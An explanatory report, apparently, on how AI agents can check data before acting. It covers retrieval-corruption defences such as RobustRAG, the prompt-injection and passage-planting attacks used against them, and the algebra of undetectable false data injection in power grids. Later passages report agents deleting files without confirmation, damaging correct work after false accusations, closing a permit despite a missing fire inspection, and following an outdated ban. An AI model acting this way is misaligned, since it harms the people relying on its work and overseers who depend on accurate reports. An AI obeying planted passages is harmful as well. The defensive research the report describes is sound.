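Engineers often want a guarantee of a correct answer rather than a good average accuracy. If up to f sources may give any false answer, a reader needs at least 2f + 1 sources in total, so that the true answers outnumber the false ones. This assumes that the reader hears from every source, that sound sources all give the same answer, and that no more than f sources fail.

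Comparing sources can fail when a shared cause makes several of them wrong in the same way. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle after take-off from Bilbao. The third sensor was correct, but the flight computers relied on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down before the crew recovered control.

The requirement rises when several computers have to agree with each other and some may send false messages. In the early 1980s, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that agreement then takes at least 3f + 1 computers, where f is the number that may be faulty. Three are therefore too few when one may be faulty. Suppose servers A, B and C must agree on whether A has approved a refund. A sends B "pay", but C reports to B that A sent "refuse". Either A sent them different messages or C's report is false.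 B receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot determine which server is faulty.

Adding a fourth server, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send each other the message they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If A is working correctly, at most one of the others can distort its message, so the majority still matches what A sent. If A is the faulty server, the other three are working correctly and all see the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

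This result assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when one is missing, and that messages carry no signatures. If messages had signatures that nobody could forge, C could not misreport A's message, and the honest servers could agree however many others lied. But if messages can be delayed for an unknown time, agreement takes 3f + 1 participants even with signatures. With n participants, a server can wait for only n − f answers, because the f faulty ones may never reply. Up to f of those answers may be false, leaving as few as n − 2f true ones. The true answers must outnumber the false ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

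A refund agent that reads all its sources and decides alone needs only 2f + 1 sources to tolerate f bad ones. If it can't wait for slow sources, it needs as many as the servers do, which is four to tolerate one bad one. Servers can also agree on a false answer. If all four copied their ledgers from the same faulty scanner, they would all report the wrong status, even though each reported its ledger accurately.

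### How RobustRAG votes on passages

An ordinary retrieval system gives the model all the passages it finds at once, so one false passage can influence how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps the passages apart. In its keyword version, it works like this:

1. The search returns ten passages about, for example, the world's highest mountain.
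2. The model answers the question ten times, using one passage each time. If a passage doesn't help, it answers "I don't know".
3. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating "Fuji" 50 times in one answer still counts once.
4. The program discards rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from those that remain, without seeing the passages again.

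With multiple-choice questions, the program can count votes. Suppose an attacker can replace two of ten passages. If six of the eight genuine passages lead to "Everest" and two lead to "K2", the attacker can raise K2 to at most four votes, so Everest wins whatever the false passages contain. In general, the guarantee holds when the winner's lead among the genuine passages exceeds the number of false ones.

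Xiang and colleagues proved that one false passage in ten could not make RobustRAG's answer wrong on 69% to 71% of multiple-choice test questions and 26% to 38% of those with short written answers. In actual attacks, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, while an undefended system did so up to 97% of the time on short-answer questions. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as the undefended system.

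The certificate applies only to a test set, because computing it requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. A shop could not use it to confirm that a particular live answer is safe. The certificate also covers only a limited number of false passages, and the certified share falls to zero when five of ten are false. If eight genuine web pages had copied the same old mistake, RobustRAG would repeat it even without an attacker. The method was also built for questions that a single passage can answer. It would fail on a question that needs one fact from the refund policy and another from the courier's contract, because no passage contains both.

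### What has improved since RobustRAG

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, the program picks the one with higher-ranked search results. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

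The table compares the two systems using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the attacker controlled one document.

| Task | Attack | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news | None | 71 | 76 |
| | Top-ranked document | 68 | 70 |
| | Lowest-ranked document | 70 | 76 |
| Writing biographies | None | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| | Top-ranked document | 60.4 | 77.9 |
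| | Lowest-ranked document | 61.4 | 79.0 |

The attacks in the table were prompt injections, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts. The biggest gain is in long answers. Using search rank is more debatable. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making high positions hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues had chosen not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

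ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it depends on how well the second model detects contradictions. If that model makes few enough errors and at most a fifth of the documents are false, the chance of choosing a false document falls rapidly as the number of documents grows. If the model made no errors, the method would tolerate any share of false documents below half.

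*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking the main model about each passage separately. It converts small groups of passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then chooses a group close to most of the others. With a fifth of the passages false, the system answered 71% of questions correctly in one test and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. Its certificate limits how far false passages can shift the combined meaning, but a small shift could still change "delivered" to "not delivered". The method also requires more than half of the possible groups to contain no false passages. With ten passages in groups of three, one false passage leaves 84 of the 120 groups clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half.

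In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model and remove the passages that stand out from the majority. They prove that this removes every false passage if most passages are true and the false ones change the model's state differently enough from the true ones. The second condition is strong, and they acknowledge that some false passages will not meet it.

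None of these guarantees covers an attacker who supplies most of the passages. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five varied false passages per question in systems that read five passages. The systems gave the planted answer 57% to 76% of the time when defended by RobustRAG and 89% to 94% of the time when defended by ReliabilityRAG.

These methods suit questions that many documents answer, but a parcel's status may have only two or three sources. The shop would gain more by choosing a source whose errors have a different cause. If the order table depends on the depot scanner, the driver's photograph of the parcel on the doorstep is a better check than another page that gets its data from the scanner.

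## Detecting records that look wrong

A shop can examine a record for signs of error even when it has only one source for a fact, or too many records to check each one against a second source. Programs have long done this with rules and statistics, and developers now also ask language models whether a record is plausible.

### Rules and ranges

A rule check tests a record against conditions written in advance. The shop could require a refund amount to be a number between zero and the price of the order. It could also reject a delivery date before the dispatch date, or a "lost" status on a parcel that has a recipient's signature. *Ensembling LLM-Induced Decision Trees for Explainable and Robust Error Detection* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples from a customer table, such as an age of −5 and an age that does not match the birth date.

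Rules take little compute to run, and when a record breaks one, it is clear exactly what is wrong. But rules catch only the mistakes that the people who wrote them thought of. Hospitals use general rules, such as one that forbids pregnancy codes for male patients. In *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025), a language model wrote tests specific to particular groups of patients, which found 20 to 43 discrepancies per group in records that had passed standard checks.

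A range rule also needs a known range. If nobody has established the normal range for a measurement, *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends returning "no-reference" instead of "implausible", and advises against asking a language model to supply the range. An agent can then tell an unchecked value from one that failed the check.

Statistical checks take their limits from past data. *EHR2Path* (2025) tests computer-generated hospital records by flagging any value outside the middle 98% of real values, and any change from one step to the next that is larger than 99% of real changes. The shop could set similar limits on refund amounts, but they would flag about 2% of ordinary refunds even if every record were correct, and they would miss a fraudulent refund for an ordinary amount, such as $80.

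### The residual test

Power grid operators can test meter readings against each other, because the laws of physics connect them. Their software estimates the state of the grid, x, from the readings, z. A simplified model relates the two:

z = Hx + e

Here H is a matrix, or grid of numbers, that gives the reading each meter should show for any state, and e is the meters' errors. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the actual readings, z, then subtracts the readings expected from that estimate, Hx̂, to get the residual, z − Hx̂. An alarm sounds when the residual's overall size, or norm, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

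Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same line. The true value is 100 and the threshold is 3. The best estimate is then the average of the two readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 100 | 100.5 | 0.7 | No |
| 104 and 100 | 102 | 2.8 | No |
| 110 and 100 | 105 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 110 and 110 | 110 | 0 | No |

In the third row, each reading is 5 away from the estimate, so the residual is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. In the last row, both meters are wrong by 10, but their readings match, so the residual is 0.

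The threshold has to allow for ordinary measurement errors. If each meter's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, sound meters will set off the alarm about 0.27% of the time at a threshold of 3. A control room that ran the test every minute would get about four false alarms a day. With a threshold of 4, it would get one about every 11 days, but one meter could then be wrong by 5.6 instead of 4.2 without setting off an alarm.

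### A false change that the test cannot detect

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the last row of the table is an example of a general weakness. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by some amount c. The attacker adds Hc to the readings, which is exactly the change that the meters would show if the grid's state had really shifted by c. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

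(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false change cancels out, so the residual is the same as before. In the example, c is 10 and Hc adds 10 to both readings. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones will pass too, however large c is.

In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set one chosen part of the estimate by altering only 10 meters. Real attacks would be harder because, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain in a longer version of the paper, an attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and alter meters that are often in protected places. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. The proof uses the simplified model, which is less accurate for large grids.

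A third meter that the attacker cannot reach would help in the two-meter example. Readings of 110, 110 and 100 give an estimate of 106.7 and a residual of 8.2, which triggers the alarm. But some older methods then discard the reading furthest from the estimate. Here that is the correct reading of 100, and without it the software would estimate 110 with a residual of 0. Liu and colleagues describe this as a known problem when several bad readings are related, and engineers have developed more elaborate methods for it.

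The shop's rules have the same weakness. If an intruder changes "delivered" to "lost" but leaves the recipient's signature on file, a rule can catch the conflict. But if the intruder also deletes the signature and the delivery time, the fields are consistent and comparing them can't expose the change.

Catching a false record takes information from outside it. *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) points out that a control centre forecasts electricity demand, so it would doubt readings that imply an implausibly large change. A shop could compare the number of parcels marked as lost that day with the courier's usual loss rate. This might reveal a faulty scanner that marked hundreds of parcels as lost, but it probably wouldn't reveal one false claim.

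### Why most alarms are false

When false records are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a shop's AI agent reads 10,000 records a day, 10 of them false, and a check catches 90% of the false records but wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. The check raises 9 justified alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are justified. If each alarm takes three minutes to investigate, an employee will need more than ten hours to find the nine false records.

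Catching the tenth false record would barely change the percentage of alarms that are justified, so the shop needs fewer false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the check would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 true records for half of its alarms to be justified.

An employee who sees about 22 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alarms without reading them. Similarly, users of Anthropic's coding agent pay less attention to approval requests as they receive more of them.

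Experiments can understate the share of agents' error reports that are false alarms, because they plant many more errors than an agent would normally meet. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value and 26.8% of trials with no fault. At those rates, 69% of reports would be justified if the two kinds of trial were equally common, but only about 2% would be if 1 in 100 tool returns were false.

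### Language models as judges of plausibility

A language model can use its general knowledge to detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Kraishan gives the example of a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. In the maths test by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, a corrupted tool gave 8 as the only solution to x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that such equations typically have two solutions, then solved the equation and found the missing one, 3. A range check would have accepted the tool's answer, which was correct but incomplete.

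Commercial tools still rely mostly on rules and simpler statistical methods. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger et al., 2026) found that every tool it examined supported rules, but no provider used a language model to validate the data itself.

False alarms are one good reason to be cautious when a model flags a record as wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge individual cells in a hospital table where 4.8% of cells were wrong. The model found 84% of the errors, but only 13% of the cells it flagged were wrong. It caught 90% of typos but none of the conflicts between fields, perhaps because it judged one cell at a time. These figures are rough because they come from a sample of 50 rows.

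GPT-5 was more useful when it wrote the checks and a program applied them. Wang and colleagues gave it a summary of the table and some sample rows, and it designed several decision trees. Each tree is a series of tests, such as whether a code has the right format, and ends in a verdict of "error" or "clean". Small neural networks handled relationships between columns that were too complicated for a simple rule. The method then combined the trees' verdicts, giving more weight to trees that seemed more reliable. On the hospital table, it found 69% of the errors, including 84% of the conflicts between fields, and 84% of its flags were correct. It missed more errors than GPT-5 did alone, but an employee would waste far less time on false alarms.

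Models can also overlook errors because of how a table's rows are ordered, even when the order doesn't affect the correct answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked three models to list every row with an error that mattered to a question. The models found all of these rows in 44% to 61% of trials when the rows were near the top of the table, and in 59% to 73% when they were near the bottom. They also did worse when the rows with errors were further apart.

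Models can mishandle an error even when they know where it is. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues marked the bad cells, models that could run code were still 39 to 59 percentage points less accurate than they were with a repaired table. Inspecting the table in several random orders and giving models explicit guidance on handling errors raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points across five models, but took extra computation.

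### Errors that fit the context

Models are worst at catching errors that look normal. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reports a test in which a model checked a table of facts from research documents after researchers had planted errors in it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column. It cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. Each of these entries was real information, so it probably looked reasonable by itself.

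*FACTWASH* (2026) tested whether a model could detect when a stored memory would mislead a later reader. On memories from a real extraction program, nearly everything the model flagged was misleading, but it missed 14 of the 20 memories that a person had flagged. In its explanations, the model often wrote that the memory preserved the "core fact". A judge like this could easily approve the change from "the customer reports that the parcel never came" to "parcel never came". A larger model did better but still missed some. The test used only one set of instructions, so different wording might help.

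Claims about events after a model's training are also hard to judge, because the model may have nothing to compare them with. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer as various simulated US adults and rate how believable such claims were from 1 to 7. On average, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. The gap was 1.27 points when it had general knowledge of the topic and 0.28 when it reported no reliable factual basis for judging the false claims.

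Before some of the tests, Guo and colleagues gave the model a description of common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and authority, and a reminder that using a tactic does not make a claim false. This widened the overall gap to 2.06 points. Without the reminder, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones. The method probably wouldn't help a refund agent much, since a status of "lost in transit" contains no persuasion.

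Yang and colleagues found a related pattern in agents that search the web, which repeated planted answers more often on questions whose true answers change quickly. This may be reasonable, because a model's memory of such facts is likely to be out of date. But it makes the agent less able to catch a false record about something recent, such as a parcel's location.

A model's common sense can also be wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that labelled a genuine video as fake partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date. An ordinary date check would have accepted the date, so it makes sense to leave such checks to a program.

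### Learned doubt signals

Researchers can train a program to recognise signs of trouble instead of asking a model for its opinion. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents did worse with misleading evidence than with none, tried to use the first search alone to predict which runs would fail. Their program used simple clues, such as how many words the question shared with the result. Its AUC was 0.80 for one model and 0.85 for another. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

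The AUC fell to about 0.75 for both models when the false results were all on related topics. It fell to 0.516 in a new setting where only the first search was misleading and later searches returned true evidence. The program had learned to predict failure from a bad start, but agents in that setting could recover.

Other researchers build uncertainty estimates into world models, which are programs that predict how an agent's surroundings will change after each action. An agent can use these predictions to plan. A world model can make a very definite prediction about a situation unlike any in its training data, so a definite prediction does not show that the model was trained on relevant examples.

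Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, therefore separate the prediction from the amount of evidence behind it. Their model gives each possible outcome an evidence score, and the total is S. Its doubt is

u = W / (W + S)

where W is a fixed number, such as 2. With a total of 198, the doubt is 1%. With a total of 2, it is 50%, even if the scores favour the same outcome just as strongly. During training, a penalty pushes the evidence towards zero, and only situations that the agent has actually experienced keep it high. When the agent imagines several steps ahead, the doubts accumulate, because each imagined state depends on the ones before it.

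Wen and colleagues trained agents in a simulated maze, then opened a door to a room the agents had never seen. Across four world models, the doubt signal separated views of the new room from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.96. Most alternative signals scored below 0.5, meaning they usually gave the new room lower novelty scores than the old ones. The room had the same kind of walls as the rest of the maze, so the ordinary models made definite predictions about it. In another test, the doubt signal gave a warning before all 20 falls by a simulated agent, while a standard measure of the predictions' spread gave none.

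The agent can also act on its doubt signal. In one run, Wen and colleagues repainted part of a dead end, and the agent turned around when the signal stayed high. It reached its goal in 190 steps, while an identical agent that ignored the signal took 362. This is a single demonstration. The repainting also moved no walls, so the layout the agent had learned was still correct, and the signal was responding to an unfamiliar appearance.

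Unfamiliar data is often worth checking, especially when it comes from a camera or another sensor. But a false "lost in transit" record looks like the thousands of true ones a refund agent has already read, so a check for unfamiliar data would probably miss it. The check would be more likely to flag an honest customer with an unusual claim. Some researchers look for other signs of doubt with probes, small programs that read a language model's internal state.

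## When to check before an irreversible action

Every check takes time or money, and some checks block correct actions. Checking matters most before an irreversible action, meaning one that nobody can undo, or that would take far more time or money to undo than to check. A shop can survive an occasional bad $80 refund, so the example below has higher stakes.

### Weighing a check against its cost

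Suppose a company's agent reads a record saying that a database backup is obsolete. Deleting the backup saves £2,000 in storage over the next year. If the record is false, the company loses data that it will have to rebuild for £200,000. The decision depends on six quantities:

- q is the chance that the record is false, which a second source can raise or lower.
- L is the loss from acting on a false record.
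- B is the gain from acting on a true record.
- c is the cost of a check.
- d is the share of false records that the check catches.
- f is the share of true records that it wrongly blocks.

If the agent acts without checking, the average result is

(1 − q)B − qL

With a check, the agent acts on a share 1 − f of the true records and 1 − d of the false ones. The average result is then

(1 − q)(1 − f)B − q(1 − d)L − c

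The second result is better than the first when

qdL > c + (1 − q)fB

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the loss from running the check plus the average gain lost when it blocks sound actions.

Suppose 0.5% of records are false, and a £5 check catches 80% of them but also blocks 2% of sound deletions. Checking would save an average of £800 per deletion and cost about £45, so the agent should check. Over 1,000 deletions, five would rely on false records, and the check would catch four of them, saving £800,000. Running the checks would cost £5,000, and blocking about 20 sound deletions would cost another £40,000.

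Now suppose the storage provider keeps deleted files for a month and will restore them for £500. With L at £500, the left side falls to £2 and the right side is still about £45, so the agent should delete the backup without checking. This assumes someone notices the mistake within the month. Otherwise, the loss is £200,000 again.

The agent can also leave the backup alone, which in this example gains and loses nothing. It should act only if the expected result is positive, so the best choice depends on q as follows.

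| Best choice | If a mistake costs £200,000 | If a mistake costs £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | q below 0.03% | q below 10% |
| Check, and delete if the record passes | q from 0.03% to 4.7% | q from 10% to 95% |
| Leave the backup alone | q above 4.7% | q above 95% |

If there is a 6% chance of a £200,000 mistake, the agent should keep the backup even when the check finds nothing wrong, because the check misses a fifth of false records.

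A company can make false alarms much cheaper by having an employee review blocked actions instead of cancelling them. If each review costs £20 and the employee always decides correctly, the right side falls from £45 to less than £6.

The rule assumes that q is fixed, but a fraudster has more reason to falsify a record that controls a large payment, so q may rise with the amount at stake. The rule also relies on averages, so a company that would go bankrupt from a single £200,000 loss should check more often than the rule implies. Some losses have no agreed monetary value, such as the deaths in the Minab school strike, which involved an outdated record in an AI-assisted targeting system.

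### Waiting for more information

Waiting is sometimes the best check. Suppose an audit next week will establish for certain whether anyone needs the backup, and another week of storage costs £40. Deleting the backup now without a check has an expected value of £990. The £5 check raises this to about £1,745, and waiting for the audit raises it to £1,950.

If D is the cost of the delay, waiting for conclusive information is better than acting now without a check when

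qL > D

Here qL is £1,000 and D is £40, so the agent should wait. If the provider can restore the backup for £500, qL falls to £2.50, which is less than D, and the agent shouldn't wait.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government can put off developing a wild valley, but may never be able to restore it once developed. If the government will learn more about the valley's value, preserving it now has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. This benefit exists even if the government is indifferent to risk, but disappears if the government will learn nothing that could change its decision.

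Delay can also do harm. Suppose an agent reads that an intruder has broken into a server that holds customer data. The intruder may copy more of it every minute the agent waits, and nobody can undo that either. The agent could disconnect the server immediately, which is easy to reverse, and wait for better evidence before wiping it.

In unusual cases, the check itself removes an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once, but cannot change anything it has read. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a record they should have left alone in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. The set-up is fanciful, but ordinary checks can also have side effects. For example, asking a suspected fraudster for more documents warns them of an investigation.

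### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

He later told the Washington Post that he expected a real attack to be massive, because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

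Petrov's reasoning fits Bayes' rule. A fault could easily produce five false launches, while an attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of five was evidence of a fault. Waiting would have brought more information, since radar would have picked up real missiles within minutes. But those minutes were a large part of the time Soviet leaders would have had to respond.

Petrov's case shows that a person can use knowledge from outside a system to reject a false warning that the system presents as reliable. It doesn't show how often people get this right, and Petrov is famous partly because he did. He was never certain the warning was false, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. No one knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because others would have decided whether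 to retaliate.

### Which records agents choose to check

An agent that can make only a few checks should check the records that could change its decision. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received six short notes from earlier work and could look up the sources of two. According to one note, a discount had driven customers away and nobody should use it again. A newer record had withdrawn that ban, and an agent that looked up the note's source would also see the newer record.

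The agents looked up this note in 20.1% of cases, compared with 66.9% when Nakayashiki removed the ban from it. Their final decision followed the outdated ban in 77.3% of cases. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat of the test and in a separate scenario about choosing a supplier.

The agents used the newer record once they saw it. In the main test, all 32 that looked up the note under the outdated ban made the decision that the newer record supported. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that note, such decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten more models showed the same pattern.

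That intervention required knowing which note was out of date, and a real company would not know this. A more practical remedy was to tell agents, in one sentence, to prefer notes that state a limit on an action they are considering. In a version with three such notes, this raised the share of correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points. Showing the date of each note's latest source record made little difference to what agents checked.

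The outdated ban made agents too cautious, so this experiment does not measure how often an outdated permission leads to a destructive action. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 of which tested whether misleading context led the agent to act unsafely. Another model judged 77.9% of the runs in those 67 scenarios to be unsafe.

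In one example, an agent was handling a building permit. A summary stated that the building had passed every inspection, but the source records showed that it still needed a second fire-safety inspection. The agent opened the source records, then reported that it found no problem and closed the permit. As in the other scenarios, a simulated user had been pressing the agent to hurry, so the 77.9% reflects pressure as well as trust in bad data. Across all scenario types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted unsafely less than 10% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so more than 80% of the time.

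### When a record changes after the check

A record can be true when an agent checks it and false by the time the agent acts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with 16 operations on a database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In one, an agent plans to put a new copy of some data into live use because the copy has passed its tests. Before the agent acts, another program either updates an audit note, which is harmless, or records that the copy has now failed.

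Zheng and colleagues timed these changes to fall between the check and the action. With that timing, a separate check just before the action allowed unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. The rate would be lower in ordinary use, where few changes would fall in that gap.

The remedy is for the database to check and act in a single step. It can refuse the action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it, or it can test the facts that make the action safe, such as whether the copy still has a pass. Both methods prevented every unsafe change in the main trials, but the version check also blocked 80% of the harmless changes. Testing the facts blocked no harmless changes and typically took 0.19 milliseconds, but it missed all five additional hazards that involved conditions nobody had listed.

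The surrounding software should also keep track of which version the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number the model wrote, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had been given.

Longer gaps between decision and action need more than a last-second check. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends storing each decision with the facts it depends on, sending the agent relevant updates for as long as it can still change the decision, and checking again whether any change is in effect. The tests behind this advice used artificial streams of decisions.

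### Checking the action itself

A program can also inspect an action before it runs, which *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls pre-action verification. Althoubi tested such a program on 9,930 typed commands for 482 software tools. It checks that the command is well formed, that the tool exists and that the tool accepts the options given. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds. When it left one ambiguous kind of option undecided, false rejections fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many invalid commands.

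All the false rejections came from the check on options, because the program builds its list of valid options from each tool's help text, which it sometimes misreads. The other two checks caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting any valid ones. A developer could therefore let those two checks block commands and have the options check only give a warning.

Althoubi created the invalid commands artificially, so the detection rate may differ for agents' real mistakes. More importantly for false data, the program tests whether a command is valid, not whether it is right. An instruction to delete a backup has the same form whether or not the company needs the backup. In the rule above, d would therefore be close to zero for false records, even if the program detects typing errors well.

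The method is more useful when the false data concerns what the agent is about to change. For example, if an agent plans to replace lines 40 to 52 of a program and someone then adds a line above them, the agent will replace the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, edits that relied on line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files after such a shift. Edits that quoted the existing code and required an exact match corrupted none, because they failed with an error if that code was not at the expected location.

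An agent has to look for evidence about the world to catch a false record. Oh and Ok (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, point out that a wrong action can pass every check that looks for reasons in its favour. Before any action that would change something, their agent predicts the effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one without changing anything. It acts only if none of them turns out to be true. For instance, before deleting the backup, it might check whether any program has opened it recently.

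This method's success rate on difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, was 14.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's when the model reasoned at length and 25.2 points higher when it did not. These figures measure task completion, not how much harm the method prevents.

An agent may not look for contrary evidence unless a tool indicates that it exists. Suppose a shop has two customers with the same name, and a search returns only the first. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that the newest models looked for a second matching record only when a tool signalled that there was one. Adding a line to the agent's instructions worked less well, because it made agents less willing to act by about the same amount whether there was one matching record or two. It is better for the search tool to list every match or check another detail, such as the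 customer's street.

### Checking before trying again

An agent can also be wrong about whether its last action succeeded. Suppose the refund agent sends $80, but the connection fails before the payment service replies. The agent sees an error and may conclude the payment failed. If it tries again, the customer could receive $160.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a program that checks whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. The program also attaches the same identifying key to each attempt, so services that support such keys can ignore duplicates. They ran 300 simulations with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

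At the highest rate of faults, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking. With only 25 runs per condition, two of the six reductions in duplicates fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

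In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried completed 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for one that also retried. The difference could be chance, but a retry does create another opportunity for a duplicate. The check can also miss the payment if it reads a copy of the database that does not yet include it. It would be safer to wait and check again than to assume that the payment did not go through.

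### When someone blames correct work

A false complaint can lead an agent to destroy correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but a message or file blames the work for a later problem. The agent can find evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter are in systems it cannot reach. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for more information.

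In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% of runs. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding and citing evidence that the accusation was false. Similarly, the Qwen models repeated a tool's wrong number after calculating the right one.

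Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The second was a gate in the surrounding software that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third applied the same gate only when the agent's recent messages showed signs of a false confession or of ignoring evidence.

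| Safeguard | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The gates prevented slightly more damage than the written rule, even though agents accepted the blame somewhat more often. This makes sense because a gate can stop the action after the agent has reached the wrong conclusion.

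However, every accusation in these tasks was false, so a gate that blocked every correction would have prevented all the damage. The results therefore don't measure f, the share of justified corrections that a safeguard would block. A company also needs to know f, because real complaints are often right.

### What developers tell their models

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

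In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked, but they also count it as a fault if Claude checks in more than necessary on simple tasks. These two concerns correspond roughly to L and the burden of checking, although neither company gives a formula or threshold.

Models do not always pause when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that when a user asked to archive one file and then permanently delete everything in a folder, Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation. Anthropic has recorded incidents among its own staff in which a model misread an instruction and deleted shared code branches, or tried to restructure a live database.

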